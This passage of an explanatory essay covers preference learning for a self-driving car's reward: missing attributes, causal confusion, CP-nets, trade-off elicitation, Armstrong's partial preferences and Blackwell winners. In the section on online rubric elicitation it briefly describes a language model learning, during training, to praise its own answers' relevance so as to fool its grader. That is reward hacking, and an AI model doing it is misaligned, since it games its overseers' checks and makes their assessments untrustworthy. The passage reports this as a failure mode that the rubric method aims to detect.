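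The researchers gave the participants reward functions to use instead of their own tastes, and trained them to calculate each mushroom's score. The participants could therefore tell from these functions which attributes mattered, whereas a passenger has to work that out for herself and may get it wrong.

### Whose list of attributes?

If a passenger cares about something that isn't on the engineers' list of attributes, the algorithm will tend to explain her preference by a listed attribute that is correlated with that thing.

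Suppose she has a weight of 0.4 on speed, 0.6 on distance and none on smoothness, but the list contains only speed and smoothness. Cars that hang back brake less often, so suppose that in the drives she sees, every difference of 0.1 in smoothness comes with a difference of 0.08 in distance. The difference in her reward is then

0.4 · Δspeed + 0.6 · Δdistance = 0.4 · Δspeed + 0.48 · Δsmoothness

The algorithm can fit her choices perfectly with a weight of 0.48 on smoothness, which she doesn't care about. The mistake appears when the car finds a drive that breaks the pattern, such as following a lorry very closely at a steady speed. If that drive scores 0.7 on speed, 0.9 on smoothness and 0.1 on distance, the car gives it a reward of 0.71. A drive with the same speed score, but 0.6 on smoothness and 0.8 on distance, gets only 0.57. Her own rewards are 0.34 for the first drive and 0.76 for the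 second.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced this error with a simulated robot that feeds a patient. The robot learned its reward from simulated comparisons of trajectories. It succeeded in 97.3 percent of attempts when the algorithm could observe everything the comparisons depended on, and in 4.0 percent when the algorithm couldn't observe the food. In the second case, the learned reward put too much weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, so the robot brought the spoon close but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99.0 percent of the time, so the limited view was enough to do the task but not to learn the reward.

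Listing every possible attribute is risky. In another task, Tien and colleagues included irrelevant attributes, such as joint speeds, when a simulated arm had to learn to reach a target. After 52,326 comparisons, the learned reward correctly predicted 96.6 percent of unseen comparisons. But the arm folded up and spun, because high joint speeds were slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. It reached the target in 10 percent of attempts, compared with 82.7 percent for an arm trained on the true reward. The more irrelevant attributes the researchers included, the worse the arm did. They suggest asking people which attributes matter and removing the others. Descriptions like those in the mushroom study could show which attributes to keep.

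### Noticing that something is missing

A robot can at least avoid inferring the wrong preference from a correction. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) considers a person who pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her. The robot's list of attributes includes distance from the table but not distance from people. The push also happens to lower the arm a little, so the robot concludes that she wants it nearer the table.

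Their remedy relies on the idea that people don't waste effort. Someone who wanted the arm lower would push it straight down, not mostly sideways. The robot estimates how well the push fits its list with

β̂ = k / (2 · [E − E*])

Here E is the squared strength of the push, E* is the squared strength of the weakest push that would have changed the listed attribute by the same amount, and k is 7 for an arm with seven joints. If E is 10 and E* is 9.5, the push was efficient and β̂ is 7. If E is still 10 but E* is 1, β̂ is 0.39, and the robot should learn little from the push.

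Twelve people corrected a real robot arm with and without this safeguard. When they corrected an unlisted attribute, the safeguard brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to what they had been asked to achieve, and they noticed fewer unwanted changes. When they corrected a listed attribute, it made no significant difference. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) also applies the idea to demonstrations. It explains that tracking uncertainty over the weights isn't enough, because doing so still assumes that one of the algorithm's candidates is correct.

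An engineer could also find gaps in the list by checking whether the preferences the algorithm records contradict a passenger's answer. Suppose she picks X over Y and says only that it stayed further from the lorry, when distance isn't on the list. She has mentioned no listed attribute, so one of the swaps exchanges all of them. This turns X into Y and Y into X, and the algorithm records that she prefers Y, although she picked X.

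### Adding to the list

Once a robot detects that an attribute is missing, it can ask the person to teach it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the person does this with "feature traces". She moves the robot's arm from a position where the attribute is strongly present to one where it is absent, for example from directly above a laptop to a safe distance away. Each position should have less of the attribute than the one before. Traces in the paper's comparison experiments averaged 39 positions, and a trace of that length contains 741 ordered pairs. Ten such traces give 7,410 pairs, plus 90 labels that treat the starting points as equal to each other and the end points as equal to each other.

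A small neural network learns the attribute from these labels using the Bradley–Terry formula. The robot adds the attribute to the list with a weight of zero, then uses the push it couldn't explain to update the weight. This separates learning what the attribute is from learning how much it matters.

When an expert did the teaching, the resulting rewards were closer to the true reward than those learned from complete demonstrations. Twelve users then taught three attributes by moving a simulated arm with a cursor. On average, their attributes were less accurate than the experts', though not significantly, and far better than random ones. Rewards built on the users' attributes were still better than rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. But all the users had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which attributes to teach. Bobu and colleagues also doubt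 that people would know how to teach something as abstract as comfort, which is a serious limit for cars. A passenger also can't move a car by hand, though she might instead watch it gradually widen the gap to a lorry.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to robots that start with an empty list of attributes. People teach each attribute separately before the robot learns how to combine them. This usually worked better than learning from demonstrations, but the results were less clear when novices taught the attributes in simulation.

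Engineers can also teach a model new attributes with examples. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022), they rank clips, for instance from gentlest steering to sharpest, and the model learns a score that reproduces the ranking. About 200 labelled clips were enough for two attributes. A user then watches the robot and asks for more or less of an attribute until she is satisfied.

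In a lane-changing task, the attributes were sharpness of steering and distance to the following car. The new method took an average of 3 to 7 requests to reach a target style, depending on the version, while the standard method took 162 comparisons of whole trajectories. However, the standard method reached every target, while versions of the new method reached between 70 and 100 percent and had most trouble with extreme styles. The researchers chose the targets, so the experiment measures how quickly a user can get a style she already has in mind. Adding an attribute takes fairly little effort with this method, but someone still has to notice that it is missing.

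*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) automates this step for language models. The models learn from rubrics, lists of weighted criteria that a second language model uses to grade answers. A fixed rubric can miss bad habits that a model develops during training, such as praising the relevance of its own answers, which fools the grader. So during training, another language model compares answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version and turns differences the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria. Eight comparisons per prompt produce about eight criteria.

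Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm that missing criteria can do. If g is the direction and size of a training step, then

‖g_true − g_listed‖ ≤ G · (sum of the absolute weights of the unlisted criteria)

where G depends on the model being trained. Finding an important criterion therefore lowers the limit more than finding a minor one, provided that its weight is right.

On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, models trained with fixed human-written rubrics won 46.4 percent of comparisons. Adding criteria during training raised this to 54.0 or 55.0 percent, depending on which earlier version supplied the other answers. When the language model drew criteria from one answer at a time, the figure was 48.1 percent, which suggests that comparing answers makes missing criteria easier to spot. The gain on school mathematics was under one percentage point. The new criteria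 and their weights come from a language model, so they may not match what users care about. A comparison can also reveal only criteria on which the two answers differ. If every drive in a car's data kept the same distance from lorries, comparing drives would not reveal distance as a criterion.

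## Combining separate answers with weights

After a passenger has compared drives attribute by attribute, the car still has to choose a whole drive for her. Sometimes her separate answers are enough. Take drives X and Y together with drive Z, which is slow and rough:

| | Speed | Smoothness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drive X | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Drive Y | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Drive Z | 0.3 | 0.2 |

One drive dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. X and Y both dominate Z, and the linear reward agrees whatever the weights are, as long as both are positive:

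R(X) − R(Z) = 0.6·w₁ + 0.1·w₂

R(Y) − R(Z) = 0.1·w₁ + 0.6·w₂

The car can therefore rule out Z, but choosing between X and Y requires knowing whether the weight on speed is above or below 0.5. This threshold depends on the pair. If one drive is better by a on speed and the other by b on smoothness, the faster drive has the higher weighted score when w₁ is above b / (a + b).

Knowing that people like smooth rides establishes only that w₂ is positive, so the weight on speed could still be anything between 0 and 1.

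Dominance also becomes rare as the number of attributes grows. If each of two drives is equally likely to be better on each of n attributes, independently, one dominates the other with probability 2 / 2ⁿ. That is half of all pairs with two attributes, and one pair in 64 with the seven that Basu and colleagues used for driving.

The car will also make mistakes if it relies on the passenger's answers to detect dominance. X and Z differ so little in smoothness that, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 and β at 5, she gets both attributes right only 59 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent when she compares the whole trajectories in a single question. In most of the remaining cases, her answers make X and Z look like a conflicting pair. Software that can measure both attributes avoids this problem if it has been told that she wants more of each.

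### When attributes add up

Using a weighted sum assumes that a passenger's preferences on some attributes don't depend on the others. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, state this condition, called preferential independence, following a 1976 textbook by Keeney and Raiffa. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if the person ranks the group's possible values in the same order whatever fixed values the rest have. If x₁ and x₂ are two settings of the group, and y₁ and y₂ are two settings of everything else, then

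x₁y₁ is at least as good as x₂y₁ exactly when x₁y₂ is at least as good as x₂y₂

This is what gives "other things being equal" a definite meaning, since it doesn't matter what the other things are equal to.

The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, when at least three attributes matter and preferences change continuously, an additive reward exists if every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest. With only two attributes, the trade-offs at different levels must also satisfy a further consistency condition. The theorem guarantees only that the reward is a sum of one score per attribute, and each score may be a nonlinear function of its attribute. The linear reward also assumes that a gain of 0.1 in speed is worth the same whether the car is slow or fast.

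Consider a passenger for whom smoothness matters more while she is reading. Her weights are 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on smoothness when she looks out of the window, and 0.3 and 0.7 when she reads:

| | Reward of X | Reward of Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking out of the window | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Reading | 0.48 | 0.68 |

Adding "reading" as an attribute with its own weight doesn't fix this, because it changes both rewards by the same amount, so her preference between X and Y still can't flip. Averaging the two sets of weights gives 0.45 and 0.55, so the car would always choose Y, even when she would rather have X.

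Her separate answers would never reveal the problem, because she prefers the faster drive and the smoother drive in both situations. The problem appears only when speed and smoothness vary together. To find it, the car has to ask her to choose between X and Y twice, once when she is reading and once when she isn't. It can then keep two sets of weights, or add a term that multiplies smoothness by whether she is reading.

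### Preferences that depend on other preferences

Some passengers' preferences on one attribute reverse when another attribute changes. Someone might enjoy brisk cornering while she watches the road but want gentle cornering while she reads. Boutilier and colleagues developed the CP-net (conditional preference network) for statements like this. For each attribute, the person names the other attributes that can affect her preference, called its parents. Without giving any weights, she then fills in a table that orders the attribute's values for every combination of parent values, other things being equal.

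In the paper's first example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. She prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. These three statements are enough to rank all four dinners:

1. fish soup with white wine
2. fish soup with red wine
3. vegetable soup with red wine
4. vegetable soup with white wine

She prefers fish soup whichever wine comes with it. Although she never said so directly, it follows that she would rather have fish soup with the wrong wine than another soup with the right wine.

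With more attributes, some pairs stay unranked. In a second example, the diner prefers meat to fish as a main course, wants fish soup before meat and vegetable soup before fish, and chooses wine to suit the soup as before. The network ranks every pair of the eight possible dinners except meat with vegetable soup and white wine against fish with vegetable soup and red wine. The meat dinner violates her preferences on soup and wine, while the fish dinner violates only her preference on the main course, which has higher priority. The tables don't specify whether violating the two lower-priority preferences is worse than violating the higher-priority one.

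To prove that one option is better than another, software looks for a sequence of changes from the worse to the better in which each step improves one attribute according to the tables. Two such steps lead from Z to X, first raising speed from 0.3 to 0.9 and then smoothness from 0.2 to 0.3. No sequence leads from Y to X, because smoothness would have to fall, or from X to Y, because speed would have to fall. The search is quick when attributes have two values and the links between them form a tree, but it can be very slow in more complex networks.

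The best option overall is much easier to find. The software sets each attribute to its preferred value, starting with those that have no parents. Boutilier and colleagues describe a medical records viewer that does this. For example, if the doctor opens one part of a scan, the software rearranges the X-ray, graph and notes to suit. The viewer can display any combination of items, so the best combination is always available. But traffic or physics may prevent a car from combining X's speed with Y's smoothness. As the paper points out, when two preferred values can't be combined, separate preferences don't determine which one to give up.

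CP-nets therefore solve a different problem from the one X and Y pose. They can represent the passenger whose preference switches between brisk and gentle cornering, but not the one who cares more about smoothness while she reads. Her table would rank "smooth" above "rough" whether or not she is reading, and it doesn't record how strong that preference is.

### Asking for the trade-off rate

To choose between X and Y, the car needs the ratio of the weights. Engineers can ask the passenger for it in several ways.

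Swing weighting starts with an imaginary drive that has the worst available score on every attribute. The passenger says which score she would most like to raise from worst to best. She gives that improvement 100 points and rates the others relative to it. Among X, Y and Z, speed ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 and smoothness from 0.2 to 0.8. If her true weights are 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for smoothness, the improvement in speed is worth 0.36 to her and the improvement in smoothness 0.24, so she should give them 100 and 67 points. Dividing each rating by the sum of the two recovers the weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

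The points depend on the range of each attribute, as they should. Suppose that on a busy road the car's options vary only from 0.4 to 0.6 in speed but still from 0.2 to 0.8 in smoothness. The improvement in speed is now worth 0.12, half as much as the improvement in smoothness, so she gives smoothness 100 points and speed 50. Her taste hasn't changed, and dividing each attribute's points by its range gives 250 for speed and 167 for smoothness, again a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4.

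Direct importance ratings don't account for how much each attribute varies among the available drives. If the passenger is asked "How important is speed to you, from 0 to 10?", she can't tell whether the question is about the difference between arriving two minutes early and two minutes late, or between one hour and three. She will probably answer from a general sense of what matters and give speed a 6 and smoothness a 4 on any road. These ratings produce the wrong weights when the software rescales each attribute so that the worst available drive scores 0 and the best scores 1, a common way to make attributes comparable. On the busy road, the correct weights for the rescaled attributes are 0.33 for speed and 0.67 for smoothness. If the car uses 0.6 and 0.4 instead, it acts as if she would give up 4.5 units of smoothness for one unit of speed, three times the true rate. It would then choose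 a drive with speed 0.6 and smoothness 0.2 over one with speed 0.4 and smoothness 0.8, although her own reward is 0.44 for the first and 0.56 for the second.

This is hardly the passengers' fault, since the question is incomplete. According to Boutilier and colleagues, engineers working on some design problems commonly assume that attributes add up and ask users only for the weights. That works if the users know which ranges the weights refer to.

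A matching question gives the trade-off rate in one step. Suppose she sees drive X and another drive with speed 0.7, and has to say how smooth the second must be for her to like both equally. If her weights are 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for smoothness, she needs 0.3 more smoothness to make up for 0.2 less speed, so she answers 0.6. Her trade-off rate is the ratio of the two differences, 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5.

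The gap in speed has to be small enough that her answer stays on the scale. If the other drive had Y's speed of 0.4, she would have to answer 1.05, which is off the scale. But a small gap magnifies errors in her answer. If she answers 0.65 instead of 0.6, the estimated weight on speed rises from 0.60 to 0.64, and an answer of 0.55 lowers it to 0.56. Few passengers could picture the difference between a smoothness of 0.60 and 0.65, so a car would have to demonstrate it. People's answers to matching questions can also differ systematically from their choices because of the prominence effect.

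Passengers don't have to give any numbers if they compare whole drives that vary in only two attributes. For example, the car shows pairs of drives that differ only in speed and smoothness. Each choice shows whether the weight on speed is above or below a threshold. If the passenger never erred, each question could halve the remaining range, and five answers would find the weight to within about 0.03. For seven attributes, six such series, each comparing one attribute with speed, would give all the weights in 30 answers.

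With realistic errors, halving soon fails. Suppose her weight on speed is 0.6, β is 5, and the two gaps in every pair add up to 1, as they do for X and Y. The first three questions have thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625. She answers them correctly with probabilities of 62, 68 and 53 percent, so she gets all three right only 22 percent of the time. The drives become more evenly matched as the car gets closer to her true rate. An algorithm that updates probabilities instead of ruling out half the range will recover from a wrong answer, but it needs many more questions.

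Holding the other attributes fixed also brings back the assumption of preferential independence. A passenger's trade-off rate between speed and smoothness on an empty motorway may differ from her rate when a lorry is close behind. Swing weighting and matching depend on the same assumption, but less visibly, because the person may not know what to imagine about everything the question leaves out.

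### Can frequency stand in for strength?

A car might be designed to avoid these questions by counting answers. If a passenger prefers the smoother drive nine times out of ten and the faster drive seven times out of ten, the car might then give smoothness the larger weight.

This is a mistake for attribute comparisons because the answers don't depend on the weights. She may name the smoother drive more consistently because the differences in smoothness were larger or easier to feel, just as a person can reliably tell which of two cars is redder without caring about color.

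When a passenger compares whole trajectories, how often they choose one over another does indicate how strongly they prefer it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal β times the difference in reward, so a car that knows β can calculate that difference from the frequency. If the car doesn't know β, it can use two pairs and divide one log-odds by the other, which cancels β. For example, a passenger with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a β of 5 picks X over Y 62 percent of the time and X over Z 88 percent of the time. The log-odds are 0.5 and 2.0, and their ratio fits only one trade-off rate, 1.5.

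The calculation requires β to be the same for both pairs, and the evidence on attribute conflict suggests it isn't. If conflict halves β for X and Y, she picks X 56 percent of the time, and the same calculation puts her weight on speed at 0.55 instead of 0.60. The car would treat her difficulty with the choice as evidence that she cares about the two attributes almost equally.

Pooled answers are harder still to interpret. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for whatever influences the answers but is missing from the training data. Its examples are annotators with different preferences, thought processes that make people seem irrational, and data from people who applied different criteria. Any of these can change how often an answer is chosen without changing how strongly anyone prefers it.

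Suppose six passengers have a weight of 0.55 on speed and four have a weight of 0.1, and nobody makes mistakes. X wins 60 percent of the votes. But the six would each lose only 0.05 in reward by riding in Y, while the four would each lose 0.4 by riding in X. If rewards are comparable between people, which is debatable, Y is much better for the group. The vote doesn't measure how strongly each passenger prefers one drive to the other.

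### Armstrong's partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has tried to solve a larger version of this problem. He wants to combine all of a person's preferences into one utility function, which scores whole states of the world as a reward function scores drives. He starts with partial preferences, such as "A is better than B", each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time.

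His original method turned each partial preference into a utility function unaffected by anything outside that preference, put these functions on a common scale, and added them up, weighted by the strength of each preference. Armstrong (2019), in *Toy model piece #5*, reports that "this method fails" and gives a counterexample. A person prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D and B to E, all equally strongly. Each preference adds half a point to the better outcome's total and subtracts half a point from the worse one's. The last column shows the alternative he proposes.

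| Outcome | Sum of preferences | Best fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −0.67 |
| D | −0.5 | −1 |
| E | −0.5 | −1 |

The sum gives A and B the same score, although the person said A was better. B gains points only because she compared it with more outcomes that she liked less. If she also said she preferred B to some outcome F, B would score higher than A. The sum also double-counts preferences that follow from others. Her preference for A over C follows from her preferences for A over B and B over C, but stating it raises the difference between A and C from 1 to 2.

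The replacement treats each preference as a target distance. For preferences that each compare two outcomes, it looks for the utilities U that minimise

Σ wᵢ · (wᵢ − [U(better) − U(worse)])²

where wᵢ is the strength of preference i. Two preferences of strength 1, for A over B and B over C, would put A and C 2 apart, while the direct preference for A over C would put them 1 apart. The best fit settles on 1.33, and A now ranks above B.

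The fit still produces rankings that the person never gave. She preferred B to C and B to D equally strongly and didn't compare C with D. The fit ranks C above D because she also compared C with A, and fitting that answer moves A and C closer together. We can't tell from her answers whether she would agree.

The strength wᵢ also sets both how far apart the outcomes should be and how much weight the fit should give to getting that distance right. Armstrong thinks that, for people, these are generally the same. But a passenger can be certain of a slight preference. She might always want the car a little warmer without minding much, and the fit would easily override her preference because it is slight.

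For X and Y, the most relevant weakness is that the formula alone cannot compare outcomes that no chain of comparisons connects. If the person has said only that she prefers A to C and B to D, the formula does not determine how A compares with B. Armstrong makes the answer unique by setting the average utility of each connected group to the same value, which here makes A and B equal. This is a convention, much like giving speed and smoothness equal weights because nobody has asked, and the missing comparison still has to come from the person.

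Armstrong's own writing suggests that this comparison will be hard to get. In *Simple and composite partial preferences*, he asks whether a valuable artefact in a cathedral is worth a firefighter's life. He considers that firefighters accept such risks, that they are probably young, and that visitors would enjoy the cathedral without this one object. He guesses that the artefact isn't worth the life, but would change his mind if the risk were lower or the artefact more valuable. He describes this answer as a combination of many simple partial preferences, very far from a single instinctive one. To give a trade-off rate, a person therefore has to do the combining that the method was supposed to do for her.

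He also revised his definition of a partial preference more than once. According to *Toy model piece #1*, an early version couldn't express "the more people smile, the better the world is", because it compared two fixed values instead of a whole scale. *Toy model piece #4* shows how "other things being equal" can fail. An ideal population might be thousands for an idyllic village and far more for a civilisation that spans the stars, so splitting the world into "number of people" and "everything else" works only locally. Driving has a milder version of this problem, because "distance from the car in front" has no value on an empty road and so can't be held fixed when comparing an empty road with a busy one.

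*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* criticises the whole programme for consisting mostly of hand-designed parts. Researchers in image recognition spent years designing features by hand, but much larger models with almost no such features later did better. The critique predicts a similar outcome for learning values. It also questions whether people are reliable guides to how their preferences should be combined. Armstrong's scheme depends on their guidance, because it adjusts the weights using people's preferences about their own preferences.

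In the discussion below the critique, a commenter suggests that software could find cases on which its candidate interpretations disagree and ask people about those. Sadigh and colleagues choose pairs of drives in roughly this way. The critic replies that people contradict themselves about situations far from everyday life. This is a serious objection to a utility function for the whole future, but a much weaker one for a car, whose passengers answer questions about ordinary journeys. The complaint about hand-designed parts is also weaker for a car, because a passenger can correct a weight on smoothness more easily than a pattern inside a large neural network.

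### What conflicting pairs are worth

Even if conflicting pairs produce the least reliable answers, removing them would leave only weak evidence of the trade-off rate. When one drive dominates the other in every remaining pair, all positive weights predict the same choices, so an engineer could estimate the rate only from choice frequencies.

Fisher information shows how much is at stake. For a whole comparison and weights that sum to one, the information about the weight on speed is

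β² · s² · P · (1 − P)

where P is the chance that the passenger picks the first drive and s is how fast the difference in reward changes with the weight. For X and Y, s is 1, because more weight on speed helps X and hurts Y. For X and Z it is 0.5. With a weight of 0.6 on speed and β at 5:

| | Chance of picking the better drive | Information about the weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X and Y (conflicting) | 62% | 5.9 |
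| X and Z (X dominates) | 88% | 0.66 |

The less reliable answer is about nine times as informative. Even if conflict halved β for X and Y, comparing them would still provide more than twice as much information as the other comparison. β would have to fall from 5 to about 1.6 for the two to be equally informative. This calculation assumes the algorithm uses the correct β for each kind of pair. If it doesn't, the conflicting pairs will also bias the estimate.

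Experiments with language models also support keeping conflicting pairs, though for a different reason. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train models on several objectives at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Their algorithm selects a pair of responses and an objective together, then requests a label for that objective alone, so each query is an attribute comparison.

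The algorithm scores each possible question by multiplying two numbers. The first is the gap between the model's current preference on the pair and the answer the algorithm predicts for the objective being asked about. The second is how much the resulting change to the model would differ from the changes produced by earlier labels for the same objective. A conflicting pair tends to score well because the model's preference can't match both labels. For example, if the algorithm predicts a 90 percent probability that the helpfulness label will favour the first response and a 10 percent probability that the harmlessness label will, the model's preference must differ from at least one of these by 40 percentage points or more. On a pair without a conflict, the gaps vanish once the model's preference matches both labels.

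To test whether conflicting pairs help, Vu and colleagues ran a second version that excluded them and used the same number of labels on the remaining pairs. They used three models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters and three datasets with two, four and five objectives. Each run had six rounds of 300 labels. Excluding conflicting pairs lowered the average reward in all nine settings. The drop was largest for two of the models on the dataset with two objectives, and smaller but consistent on the other datasets. If exclusion made no difference, nine drops in nine independent tests would happen by chance about one time in 500, but these settings share models and datasets, so they aren't fully independent.

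Excluding conflicts would also have removed much of the data. In the unfiltered version, conflicts made up 50 to 60 percent of the selected pairs with two objectives, 29 to 44 percent with four, and 58 to 80 percent with five.

In this experiment, reward models rather than people supplied the labels and scored the results, so the labels did not reflect the hesitation that makes conflicting pairs difficult for a passenger. Each label covered one objective, and the training combined the objectives with equal weights. The gain therefore came from learning to improve several objectives together, not from learning how anyone would trade one against another.

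Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, found that the value of conflicting pairs depends on how they are labelled. They train image generators, where the more beautiful of two images may match the request less well. When each pair has only one overall label, standard training pushes the model towards everything about the winner, including the attributes on which it was worse. A car trained directly on the choice of X over Y would similarly learn X's rough driving along with its speed. Jang and colleagues instead tell the model during training which image won on each attribute. Using only conflicting pairs, their method did better than standard training did on randomly selected pairs, while standard training on the conflicting pairs made the model worse.

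Their formula also shows what these labels leave out. It reverses the sign of every attribute on which the winner was worse, so that the total difference becomes

Σ wᵢ · |Δᵢ|

For X and Y this is 0.5·w₁ + 0.5·w₂, which equals 0.5 whenever the weights sum to one. The model learns from the labels to distinguish speed from smoothness, and the user decides how strongly to push each attribute when she runs the model. In a car, the passenger would have to set those strengths herself, or the car would have to learn them from her comparisons of whole drives like X and Y. The alternative is to combine her separate answers without weights, using a set of acceptable outcomes.

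## Combining separate answers with a set of acceptable outcomes

An engineer who can't get a trade-off rate from passengers can instead set minimum standards and look for a policy that is acceptable on every attribute. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a method in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*. They start with an example that uses invented numbers. Policy A drives for comfort, policy B drives for speed, and 60 percent of people prefer A overall. Policy R chooses A or B at random with equal probability. A majority prefers R to A, and a majority prefers R to B.

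A linear model of overall preference can't produce this result. In such a model, R's share of the votes against any policy is the average of A's share and B's share. Against A, R would get 45 percent, the average of 50 percent (A against itself) and 40 percent (B against A). Mixing A and B in other proportions doesn't help, because no weighted average of 50 and 40 exceeds 50.

Bhatia and colleagues suggest that A loses votes because it is poor on speed and B because it is poor on comfort, while R is acceptable on both. Overall votes can't show this, so the researchers ask people to compare the policies on each attribute. They assume linearity within each attribute but not for the overall preference.

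Whether a mixture can beat both of its parts also depends on what people see. Suppose R tosses a coin before each trip to choose between A and B, and each person compares one trip by R with one trip by A. Half of them are comparing A with itself and the other half are comparing B with A, so R gets 45 percent of the votes, whatever people think of comfort and speed. R can do better only if people judge it over several trips, or if it switches between A and B during a trip, producing a drive that neither policy would produce alone.

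### A mixture that no policy beats

The method extends an older one for a single kind of comparison. Engineers collect the answers in a preference table, which gives the percentage of people who choose each policy over each of the others. A policy that beats all the others is called the Condorcet winner, but often there isn't one. For the passenger who picks M over X, Y over M and X over Y, every drive loses to another.

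For such cases, *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) proposed the von Neumann winner, a mixture that has at least an even chance against every policy on the list. In the passenger's cycle, a car that picks X, Y or M with equal probability qualifies. Against X, it ties when it picks X, loses when it picks Y and wins when it picks M, which averages 50 percent.

A von Neumann winner always exists. Dudík and colleagues show this by treating the preference table as a game in which two players each choose a policy, and the player whose policy people prefer wins. Both players have the same options, so neither has an advantage. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees that some mixture of policies has at least an even chance of winning, whatever the opponent chooses.

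A simpler rule is to choose the policy with the highest average win rate, called the Borda winner, but adding a duplicate policy can change which one wins. Suppose a brisk policy beats a calm one 60 percent of the time and a jerky one 75 percent of the time, while the calm policy beats the jerky one 90 percent of the time. The brisk policy wins, averaging 67.5 percent to the calm policy's 65. If an engineer adds an identical copy of the jerky policy, the averages become 70 and 73 percent and the calm policy wins, although the brisk one still beats each of the others more than half the time. The brisk policy is the von Neumann winner in both cases.

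### Setting a target

With several attributes, there may be no mixture of policies that has at least an even chance of winning on every attribute against every policy. This happens with two policies, A and B, if A beats B 80 percent of the time on comfort but only 20 percent of the time on speed. Bhatia and colleagues therefore have the designer specify a target set of all acceptable combinations of results. For example, the target might be a win rate of at least 40 percent on both comfort and speed, whichever policy the car is compared against.

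| | Comfort against A | Comfort against B | Speed against A | Speed against B | Largest shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy A | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 20 points |
| Policy B | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20 points |
| Even mixture | 35% | 65% | 65% | 35% | 5 points |

The Blackwell winner is the mixture whose worst-case distance to the target set is smallest. For a mixture π, that distance is

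v(π) = max over π′ of distance(P(π, π′), S)

Here π′ is any policy or mixture that π might face, P(π, π′) lists π's results against π′ on each attribute, and S is the target set. If distance is the largest shortfall on any attribute, the even mixture is the Blackwell winner, with v = 0.05, compared with 0.20 for A or B alone.

The name refers to David Blackwell, who in 1956 studied games in which each result is a list of numbers. Von Neumann's theorem doesn't carry over to these games, as the example shows. A designer who knew which policy the car would face could copy it and get 50 percent on both attributes. If she doesn't know, she can't guarantee more than 35 percent. Blackwell's players play many rounds, and their average result approaches the target set. A designer chooses a policy only once, so Bhatia and colleagues have her choose one that gets as close to the set as possible.

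No choice of weights makes the even mixture the only winner. With equal weights, A's combined result against B is the average of 80 and 20 percent, so A, B and all their mixtures tie. With any other weights, the policy that is better on the attribute with more weight wins. These weights apply to percentages of votes, not to attribute scores as in the linear reward, so like the target set they ignore how much better one policy is than another.

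The designer still decides the trade-off, but she does so by setting the target instead of the weights. If she lowers the minimum for speed to 30 percent and leaves comfort at 40 percent, the best mixture uses A two thirds of the time instead of half. If she lowers both to 30 percent, any share of A between one third and two thirds meets the target, and the method does not rank those mixtures.

### What the theorems guarantee

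Bhatia and colleagues prove that weighting the percentages is a special case of their method. For every set of weights, some target set gives the same winners. But some target sets have a single winner that no weighting can identify, as in the example with comfort and speed.

They also prove that v is convex, so a computer can improve a mixture step by step without getting stuck at one that is only better than its neighbours. This requires the target set to be convex too, meaning that the average of two acceptable results is always acceptable. So a designer can't ask for a car that is either very comfortable or very fast but never in between. The software must also calculate distances to the target set, which is easy for simple minimums but can be slow for complicated sets.

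The number of answers needed grows roughly in proportion to

d² · k / ε²

where d is the number of policies, k is the number of attributes and ε is how much further from the target than necessary the mixture may end up. Doubling the number of attributes doubles the number of answers, while doubling the number of policies quadruples it. A list of 1,000 policies would take 40,000 times as many answers as a list of five, so the method suits a short list of driving styles much better than a search through every possible policy. For a target of at least 50 percent on every attribute, Bhatia and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better.

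Another theorem limits the harm from errors in the tables. If every percentage is within 5 points of the truth, the chosen mixture's largest shortfall is at most 10 points above the smallest possible shortfall. With 50 people, however, a percentage near 50 has a standard error of about 7 points, so this guarantee is loose for a small study.

### The driving study

Bhatia and colleagues tested the method with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who watched overhead clips of simulated cars. The cars drove on an empty road, among traffic cones, or among other cars. Policy A kept to the right-hand lane and drove slowly, B kept left and drove as fast as possible, and C was conservative. D was rewarded for moving towards other cars and obstacles, while E tended to stay in the centre lane and got ahead when it could.

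In phase one, 50 people compared all ten pairs of policies. For each pair, they said which was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to collide, and which they would choose for a journey. In the overall comparison, between 57 and 75 percent chose C over each other policy. C also won under nine weightings of the attributes. One came from people's own importance ratings, two were fitted to the data, and six were fixed in advance.

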